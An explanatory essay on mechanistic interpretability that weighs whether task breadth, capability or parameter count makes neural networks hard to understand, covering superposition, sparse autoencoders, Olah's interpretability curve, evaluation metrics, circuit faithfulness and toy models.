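# Whether interpretability difficulty tracks task breadth, capability level or parameter count

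## What could make a neural network hard to understand?

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its outputs from a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. Engineers can therefore build a network that plays excellent chess or writes working code without knowing how it does either. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by reverse engineering the network's computation. So far, researchers can write down nearly the whole algorithm of certain small networks, but years of work on others have produced only a partial catalogue of their parts.

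Explanations of why some neural networks are harder to understand than others usually point to one of three causes. Task breadth is the number of different tasks or domains the training data cover. Capability level is how well the network performs its task, and the main worry is networks that outdo human experts. Parameter count is how many adjustable numbers the network has. Which cause is responsible matters for deciding what to build. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) suggests that narrow systems may be easier to understand and verify, and Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* recommends narrow but superhuman "tool" systems because people could keep control of them. If difficulty depends on capability or parameter count instead, a highly capable narrow system could be as hard to understand as a general one.

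### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. They link neurons, simple units that each add up their weighted inputs and pass on one number, the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "a curve bends to the left here". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on analysing image networks neuron by neuron, defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons. In the simplest case, the combination contains a single neuron.

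Understanding a neuron takes more than looking at what excites it. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google with around 10,000 neurons. For the neurons that seemed to detect curves, they generated images that activate them as strongly as possible, collected the photographs that excite them most, drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated pictures until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour started. They then worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the incoming weights, checked which later neurons use the result, and set weights by hand to build a detector that behaved much like the original. They used seven lines of evidence for one family of neurons, which suggests why a network with more parts might be harder to understand.

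Some neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the connection between them has 25 possible meanings. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. When a network has more features than neurons, it can store the features as overlapping directions, so that they share neurons. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the features are active at the same time.

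That explanation is now disputed, and its leading critic is one of the people who proposed it. Olah and colleagues' example was a single circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, and attributes most apparent mixing to neurons that grow from one meaning into adjacent ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a language model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so a neuron may fire in many unrelated settings and still contribute one concept at a time. The dispute matters for parameter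 count because superposition is the main reason to expect that having too few neurons makes each one harder to read.

When a network's neurons seem to mix several concepts, researchers have turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to name than neurons, but a dictionary may split one concept across several features or merge related concepts into one. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, a frontier model may need a dictionary of tens or hundreds of millions of features. It is also now less clear that autoencoders are necessary, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons describe its computation about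 as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to read one human-defined concept, such as "the king is in check", from a network's activations. Probes work only for concepts that people have already thought of, which is a limitation when a network's skill exceeds human knowledge. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats probes as useful clues but reserves "mechanistic explanation" for something stricter. A circuit, the set of internal parts and connections that carries out one identifiable computation, comes closer to that standard. For example, one circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining features for windows and wheels.

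### Three explanations as rival predictions

Michaud and colleagues observe that the models that are best at coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. Suppose someone trained two networks of equal size to equal skill at coding, one on code alone and the other on code, history and recipes. If breadth causes the difficulty, the mixed network should be harder to understand, because it contains more mechanisms and unrelated ones may share neurons.

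One could test the effect of capability separately by comparing a single chess network at two points in its training, since the number of parameters and the task stay the same. The stronger version should be harder to explain once it chooses moves for reasons that no player has put into words. Below that level the prediction is less certain, and on one well-known view better networks are easier to interpret.

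If parameter count is the cause, then of two networks with the same training data and the same score, the larger should be harder to understand. "Harder" could mean that it takes more work to say what one neuron or feature does, or that it takes more work to account for the whole network. Extra neurons could make each part easier to explain, because fewer features would have to share a neuron, and still increase the total work. Something like this happens in language models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models in a family are usually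 more capable too, so these figures cannot separate the effect of size from that of capability.

The three causes are also less simple than they sound. "Broad training data" can mean many tasks or many varied examples of one task. A network that plays a single video game on ten thousand different levels has low task breadth but high diversity. The distinction matters because one hypothesis is that diversity makes a network clearer. An experimenter who simply adds data could therefore make the network easier or harder to understand.

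Capability is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean how skilled a network is or how far its concepts are from what people know. A network that adds numbers without a mistake outperforms any human, yet the rules of addition are taught in school. A network can also use unfamiliar concepts without being superhuman at anything. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and blur on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues had not anticipated this feature and were confused by it at first, though in retrospect they found it simple. It was hard to understand because nobody had a name for it, and a benchmark score would not reveal that difficulty.

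A network can double its parameters by widening its layers or by adding more of them. Superposition depends on width, which determines how many neurons are available to share features at a given stage. Adding layers creates more steps to trace. When inneratom-ai compared two of IBM's Granite models, the larger needed more neurons per token mostly because it had more layers. Both models are mixtures of experts, networks that send each token through only a few of their many blocks. Total parameter count is misleading for these networks because most of the parameters are idle on any given token.

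### Olah's curve

Much of the debate goes back to a graph by Chris Olah, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, that plots interpretability against model strength. Evan Hubinger (2019) reproduced it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* with an interpretation that Olah, replying underneath, called pretty accurate. The line starts high, with simple models such as linear regression, whose coefficients anyone can read. It then drops into what people now call the valley of confused abstractions, where models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use mixtures that do not quite match them. As models get stronger, their concepts become crisp and the line climbs again, peaking around human-level performance. Past that point the concepts stay crisp but become alien to people, and the line falls again.

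The curve explains interpretability by capability, with more skilled networks being easier to understand up to a point. In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reader asked where the superhuman Go program AlphaGo Zero would sit on it, and Olah replied that he could only speculate wildly. He supposed that the program has abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could grasp them with effort. He meant the curve's final descent to represent such abstractions, which are extremely useful to anyone who internalises them but take more and more work to understand. He added that even ordinary image networks contain ideas new to the person studying them, and that he had learned more than he needed to about telling dog breeds apart. Hubinger suggested that the descent reflects the human doing the inspecting, and that interpretability might keep rising or level off if the overseer's abilities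 were amplified.

Olah himself gives the graph little weight. In a later comment on a forum thread, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he explained that he had made it for a talk in about 2017 and that even then it was "a vague intuition". He did stand by a rough trend in image models, though he stressed that his observations were not systematic. A classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer between the pixels and the ten possible answers. With one hidden layer it becomes very hard. Large convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and InceptionV1 is clearer still.

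The series does not isolate a cause. Nearly everything changes between the digit classifiers and AlexNet, including the number of parameters, the variety of the pictures and the number of categories. The last step, from AlexNet to InceptionV1, is more informative because both networks learned from the same kind of photographs. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has only about a twelfth as many parameters, so extra parameters cannot explain why it is clearer. Greater accuracy might, as the curve implies. But the network's design also changed, and design seems to matter a good deal. Cammarata reports making the last layer of InceptionV1 almost entirely legible through ordinary architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data.

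Olah listed several causes of his own that could produce the same trend. One is confused abstractions, which the graph was meant to illustrate. Another is overfitting, in which a network memorises particulars of its training examples. ImageNet is a harder data set, so networks trained on it may do less of this. The later models may also have less superposition. These causes could interact. A feature that detects one very specific case is rarely active, and a network can overlap rarely active features with little interference, so overfitting might make networks harder to understand by increasing superposition. Confused heuristics might do the same. Finally, the trend could be peculiar to vision, or to the models Olah happened to study. He suspected a mixture, and thought superposition was the main factor in language models, where features tend to be much sparser. If overfitting is the main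 cause, the trend is about training data more than capability, and it gives little reason to expect interpretability to fall beyond human level.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists in language at all. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* reproduces an exchange in which he pointed out that one-layer transformers, the simplest versions of the design behind modern language models, are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images!" The thread's author replied that this fits the curve, because one-layer models are on the clear slope at the left and the large models of the day were still in the valley. Nanda answered that the diagram was wrong, because tiny image models had turned out to be hard to interpret and tiny transformers fairly easy.

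The reply preserves the curve but makes it untestable without an independent measure of where the valley begins and ends, because any clear model can be placed on a slope and any unclear one at the bottom. The thread's author met a version of this problem with GPT-3, which was already superhuman in some respects yet hard to place. Nanda's premise also needs qualifying. A one-layer network's computation is easier to trace because the path from input to output is short, but its individual neurons can still be illegible. Cammarata recalls a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer language model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's results on recent models, some with trillions of parameters, are much better, but those models aren't necessarily on the far side of the valley, since the tools have improved too.

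Commenters on the thread offered two ways of reconciling the image and language cases. One, who had found a tiny network for modular addition very clean, guessed that discrete inputs such as words and numbers suit tidy algorithms, whereas an image model must use many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. If so, the kind of input matters in its own right, which none of the three explanations includes. Another proposed changing the vertical axis to the total amount of capability that people can explain. Researchers may understand almost everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. They could explain a smaller fraction of a large model's behaviour and still explain more behaviour in total. This fraction is the coverage of an explanation, and Nanda and Olah could both be right if one meant coverage and the other meant the clarity of single neurons.

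Daniel Filan raised a more basic doubt in a review of Hubinger's post. He wrote that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. Even concepts that are easy to understand may be hard to recover from a network. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists cannot identify them from the wiring of a brain. If Filan is right, difficulty depends only partly on how crisp a network's concepts are, and a network could come to think more like a human without becoming much easier to reverse engineer.

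### Why frontier models cannot settle the question

Comparing the most advanced AI systems with their predecessors doesn't isolate what makes a network hard to understand, because developers change task breadth, capability and parameter count together. The table lists four comparisons and, for each, the explanations that would predict that one network is harder to understand. The prediction for capability assumes that the stronger network has surpassed human experts.

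| Comparison | Parameter count | Task breadth | Capability level | Explanations that predict more difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model against an older one | usually higher | higher | higher | all three |
| Frontier generalist against a small specialist | higher | higher | usually higher | all three |
| Large against small language model of one generation | higher | similar | higher | size and capability |
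| One network late in training against the same network earlier | same | same | higher | capability alone |

If a new frontier model proved harder to understand than the last, greater breadth, capability or size could each explain the result. Comparing models within a generation helps a little, since their training data are often similar, but size and capability still tend to rise together. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), though it argues for small models, acknowledges considerable evidence that larger models of the same generation have better general language understanding.

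Breadth and skill are also linked, and commercial habit is not the only reason. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent systems in any domain today are general ones, and they built a toy task to show one way this can happen. The network receives 64 random bits, plus four control bits that indicate which problem to solve. In each of four simple problems, it must determine whether a particular set of four bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In the compound problem, it must do the same for all sixteen of those bits together. None of the 40 networks trained only on the compound problem learned it within two billion examples. With the simple problems added to the training data, 27 of 40 learned it. This is probably because the network can solve the simple problems in one layer and combine the four answers in the next, instead of learning a sixteen-bit rule from scratch.

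In a case like this, that method of training does not produce an equally skilled narrow network to compare with the broad one, so the effect of breadth cannot be isolated. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad range of text. Games separate capability from breadth more cleanly. *Keep The Future Human* classes AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, as highly capable but narrow, and a network of that kind can surpass the best human players after learning only its game.

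## How is the difficulty measured?

Suppose that one network has 1,000 features and another has 1,000,000, and that people can name 90% of the features in each. A feature picked at random is equally likely to make sense in either network, but 100 features remain unexplained in the first and 100,000 in the second. At five minutes per feature, a researcher would need about two working weeks to go through the first network and about forty years to go through the second.

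The two networks have the same difficulty per part, meaning how hard it is to say what one neuron or feature does. They differ greatly in total effort, the amount of work or description needed for a full account. The example doesn't determine coverage, the share of a network's behaviour or of a list of known concepts that can be explained. Some features matter much more than others, so naming 90% of them might explain nearly all of a network's behaviour or only a little of it. Even if people could name 95% of the larger network's features, 50,000 would remain unexplained.

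The quantity that matters depends on the purpose. Correcting one mistaken fact in a network requires understanding only the parts involved, but ruling out a hidden dangerous mechanism requires considering all 100,000 unexplained features.

| Measure | What researchers record | Kind of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | how often people agree that a description fits | per part |
| Automated scores | how well a language model predicts activations from a description | per part |
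| Matching to known concepts | how closely features track the concepts on a list | per part for each match, coverage for the whole list |
| Reconstruction against sparsity | the error left when a few features rebuild the activations | coverage |
| Circuit faithfulness | the share of performance on a task that a circuit keeps | coverage of that task |
| Proof length | the computation needed to guarantee an accuracy | total effort |

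### Matching a description to a feature

A common test is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a proposed description fits them. This test can miss that a description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". But the dogs and the cat are also animals, so raters who see only those three pictures would give "animal" a perfect score too.

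Precision and recall separate the two descriptions. Precision is the share of the inputs activating the neuron that contain the concept. Recall is the share of the inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron. F1 combines them, and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

"Animal" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, because the neuron doesn't respond to three of the six animals, so its F1 is 0.67. "Dog" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.67, so its F1 is 0.8. Only "pet" has an F1 of 1. Raters who see only the top pictures measure only precision. Oikarinen and colleagues call this recall, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron, but F1 is the same either way. They tested 18 metrics by making a correct concept too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score dropped. Five metrics passed, including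 F1 and ordinary correlation.

The problem remains when a language model replaces the human raters. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus rate descriptions of features from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The model rated only text on which the feature fired, so an overly broad description could still score well. They also picked features with straightforward meanings, so the ratings do not represent the whole dictionary. Some human tests on image networks have an inflated baseline instead, because people score well even on neurons without a clear meaning.

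Researchers can avoid writing descriptions if they have a list of labelled concepts. They compute the F1 of every feature against every concept and count the concepts for which some feature scores above a threshold. *InterPLM* (2024), a study of protein models, did this with 433 biological annotations. This measures how much of the list the features cover, which may be very different from how much of the network they cover. A feature for something that nobody has labelled doesn't add to the count, even if it is crisp. As with probes, this limits tests of the capability explanation, because a network with superhuman concepts and a network with muddled ones could both match few concepts on the list.

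### Automated scores and the random-network control

A large network has far too many neurons for people to rate. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a way to automate the work. GPT-4 reads text on which a neuron fires and writes a short explanation. A language model then uses the explanation alone to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each token, and the score reflects how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

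A neuron may score low because it mixes concepts, because it tracks a single concept that people have no word for, or because the explainer did a poor job. OpenAI found that average scores rose with the capability of the explaining model, so scores from 2023 and 2026 are not comparable. High scores can also mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal role in how the model handled the concepts named in the explanations.

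Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use simpler tests. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model gets passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 activating passages and 50 random ones per feature, so guessing would score 0.5. Random passages make this test easy, so the description "animals" would score well for a feature for dogs, because few random passages mention any animal. Mixing top-activating examples with random ones is among the practices that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks.

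The scores also depend heavily on details of the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation, and compared their effects with that of changing the autoencoder's design. For activation-prediction scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Mean scores were steadier but still ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections of text, so a gap of 0.1 between two laboratories' networks might be due only to the laboratories using different text.

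Even with a standardised procedure, a high score might not reflect anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each dictionary and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token, so the test does not give everything a high score.

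In random networks, Heap and colleagues found one feature that fired on the word "small" and another that fired on "tasks". Random weights scramble a word's representation, but in the same way each time the word occurs, so an autoencoder can still find a feature for it. Such a feature is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens a feature responds to. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, whereas in random networks they mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

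Scores rose with model size in the random copies as well as the trained models, and the gap between them was clear at 70 million parameters but narrower in the largest model. A higher score for a larger network is therefore weak evidence that its learned features are clearer. It would be better to measure the gap between each trained network and a random copy of itself, then compare those gaps across sizes. Matching features to known concepts seems less vulnerable to this problem, at least in proteins. The random models in *InterPLM* had no features that matched its biological concepts, although hundreds matched single amino acids, the protein equivalent of single words.

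### What a sparse autoencoder's error shows

Most of these scores describe features that a sparse autoencoder has found, so they depend on the autoencoder too. Call a layer's activations x, the autoencoder's feature activations h, and its reconstruction of the layer x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard loss, which training makes as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

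The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, so it pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Because a dictionary can always reduce its error by using more features at once, researchers plot the error against the average number of active features.

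They usually convert the error into one of two shares. Explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Loss recovered tests the reconstruction inside the network:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

Here H is the network's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when x̂ replaces x, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace x. If these are 3, 3.7 and 10, the dictionary recovers 90% of the loss. Because zeroing a layer can severely damage a network's predictions, performance may still drop noticeably when the recovered share is high.

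Both measure coverage, and neither shows whether the features make sense. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input, which would explain nothing. The number of features is also an unreliable guide to total effort. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 features active per token. In the largest, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so only about 12 million needed an explanation.

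Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, a few common and most rare, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. In real language models, the researchers kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point, and the explanations still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal training.

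That second result is less damning than it sounds, because the directions could still turn a good way towards real features. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Freezing the directions completely lowered explained variance in one design from 0.85 to 0.58. The experiment shows that automated scores barely change when what the autoencoder can learn is heavily restricted, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder's features are arbitrary.

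Newer benchmarks combine several measures, with mixed success. Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 autoencoders on eight metrics and found that a design with slightly worse reconstruction was much better at keeping concepts separate. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited that benchmark and found that two of its metrics could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. For one of these metrics, at one setting, the average score was 0.094, and two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, only seven of 34 metrics distinguished them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Averaged automated scores were steadier, with a reliable difference of 0.016 on a fixed dictionary. This is compatible with van der Ben and colleagues' results,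 since an average over many features can stay stable while the scores of individual features vary widely.

The opening example also assumed that a network has a definite number of features, and sparse autoencoders give little support for that. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in the other. For Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features, 42% did. The overlap also fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary for a single network, so the difference between the two models doesn't show that features are less definite in larger networks.

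Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that about half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. The stable features contributed the most, and removing large numbers of unstable ones changed the network's predictions only modestly. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space, as if each run had divided it up differently. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though explanations could still score well. Stability is therefore a useful second check when automated scores fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

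### Enlarging the tool with the network

A larger network may look harder to understand only because researchers examined it with the same tool as a smaller one. Suppose both networks in the opening example get a dictionary of 10,000 features. All of the first network's 1,000 features fit, but at most 1% of the second network's do, so the autoencoder has to leave out rare features or merge related ones. The autoencoder's features will seem vaguer and its reconstruction will be worse, even if the network's own features are clear.

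Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where the less often a concept occurs, the larger the dictionary needed to give it its own feature. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary grows. They argue that a tool's resolution should match the finest structure the network has learned, but nobody knows in advance how fine that structure is.

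Using the same dictionary size for every network puts the larger ones at a disadvantage, but enlarging the dictionary in proportion to the network may favor them. Heap and colleagues gave every network a dictionary 64 times as wide as the layer it described. They suspected that scores rose with network size because each feature in a larger dictionary has less to account for. Results are most convincing when they go against the bias. For example, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used dictionaries of the same size for a small and a large protein model and still matched more known concepts in the large one. Without such a result, researchers can try several dictionary sizes on each network and see whether the difference persists.

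Scores also depend on the explaining model. A network that is more skilled or trained on more subjects may have features that a fixed explainer lacks the knowledge to describe. The network's scores would then fall, but a better explainer could prevent this drop.

### Circuits and proofs

To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep its parts intact, disable or replace everything else, and measure how well the network still performs. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) defines the circuit's faithfulness as:

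faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance on the task, C is the circuit, M is the full network and ∅ is the network with all the relevant parts disabled. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the disabled network, and 1 means it matches the full one.

A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1, even though it looks like a share of the model's behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied garden-path sentences, which lead a reader towards a wrong first interpretation. The circuit for one type of sentence scored 0.20, while the circuit for another scored 3.48 because it favoured one continuation over the other far more strongly than the full model did. The score also depends on what replaces the disabled parts of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics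 are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes to the procedure often alter the score significantly.

Faithfulness can also rank circuits wrongly, because researchers measure it in an altered network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits from several discovery methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2–24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour.

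A comparison of two networks has to account for circuit size as well as faithfulness, since a circuit that includes the whole network is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and uses the area under the resulting curve. Another option is to fix the level of faithfulness and count the parts needed to reach it, which measures total effort instead of coverage. The inneratom-ai counts for the Gemma 3 models take roughly this approach. But any circuit covers only its own task. Two networks might do arithmetic with circuits of the same size, and the broader one could still contain thousands of other circuits that the comparison leaves out.

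Proof length comes closest to measuring the total effort for a whole network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn their explanation of a network into a verifier, a program that uses the explanation and the weights to compute a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but that proof is extremely long. An explanation shortens the proof by showing which cases the verifier can treat together. Shorter proofs tend to give looser guarantees, so a fair comparison of proof lengths requires equally tight guarantees.

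*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compared proofs about the performance of 151 small transformers and found that proofs using less understanding of the model tended to be longer. It measured understanding by counting the free parameters that the explanation leaves unexplained. A proof cannot succeed just because a description sounds right, whereas an automated score can. But a proof's length depends on its writer's skill, so a long proof may mean only that nobody has found a better explanation. The method also needs precise definitions of the inputs and of a correct answer. Modular addition has both, but open-ended conversation has no agreed definition of a correct answer.

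## What should adding parameters do to a network's features?

The main argument that parameter count affects interpretability difficulty comes from superposition. With more neurons, fewer features have to share each one, but a larger network also learns features that a smaller one misses. Its neurons could therefore become easier or harder to interpret, depending on whether the number of neurons or the number of features grows faster.

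### The arithmetic of superposition

A layer of m neurons has room for m feature directions at right angles to one another, so those features don't interfere. Each feature beyond m must overlap with some of the others, so it will look slightly active whenever they are. But a layer can fit many extra features with only small overlaps, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

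At a width of m, the typical overlap, or cosine similarity, between two random directions is about 1/√m. To see why, we can represent the directions as arrows of length 1 and choose the axes so that the first arrow lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the second arrow's first coordinate. The squares of that arrow's m coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/m. This gives a typical overlap of about 0.032 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

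Training can make the directions overlap less than random ones do, but only slightly when features far outnumber neurons. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known result that the largest overlap among n directions in a space of m neurons is at least √((n − m) ÷ (m(n − 1))). For 100,000 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 0.0315, almost the same as the figure for random directions.

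Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. Suppose that each of n features is active on a fraction p of inputs, always with strength 1. The overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and it is their squares that add up:

interference² ≈ p × (n ÷ m)

Interference between features depends on how often each feature occurs (p) and the ratio of features to dimensions (n ÷ m). With 100,000 features, each active on one input in 2,000, about 50 are active at a time. At a width of 1,000, the interference is about 0.22, compared with a signal of 1 from an active feature. At a width of 10,000, it is about 0.07. Making every feature ten times rarer would have the same effect as making the network ten times wider.

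Now suppose the wider network also learns 900,000 new features, each active on one input in 20,000. Because the new features are so rare, its interference is about 0.10, less than half that of the narrow network. But it again has 100 features per neuron, and anyone who wants a complete account of the network has ten times as many features to explain.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to find out when training produces superposition. Its input is a list of n numbers, x, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it as x′:

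h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss, which adds up the squared errors over all features and examples:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so a mistake on an important feature costs more.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

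An opposite pair shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, with a value of 0.5, then h is 0.5. The network rebuilds the first feature as 0.5 and the second as −0.5, which ReLU corrects to 0. If both features have a value of 0.5, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. At 80% sparsity, both are active on one in nine of the inputs that activate at least one. At 99%, that falls to about one in 200, so the network can represent a second feature with very little added error. Without the ReLU, the −0.5 would remain as an error every time, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

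"Toy Models of Superposition" describes networks trained to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. Sparsity determined how many features each dimension held, and doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. On this account, widening a network adds features without making the network clearer, as long as there are plenty of features left to learn.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The toy model also leaves out part of what makes neurons hard to interpret. Even without superposition, features can be at right angles to one another without lining up with individual neurons, in which case each neuron still responds to several features. Reducing superposition therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that each neuron will respond to only one feature.

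### What happens when every feature fits

A toy model has a limited number of features, so a wide enough network will store them all. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, looked for the width at which this happens. They used 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features well and dropped others entirely, even though all were equally useful. Wider networks stored more features, until none were missing. The number of features per dimension peaked near that point, and beyond it, extra width could only spread the same features over more dimensions.

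The theory therefore gives opposite advice on either side of a critical width, which Guo and colleagues found to grow roughly as

m* ~ E × log(n ÷ E)

where E is the average number of features active at once. For their example, this gives about 265, up to a constant factor. Multiplying the total number of features by ten while keeping 50 active would raise it by only about 43%, whereas doubling the number active would nearly double it.

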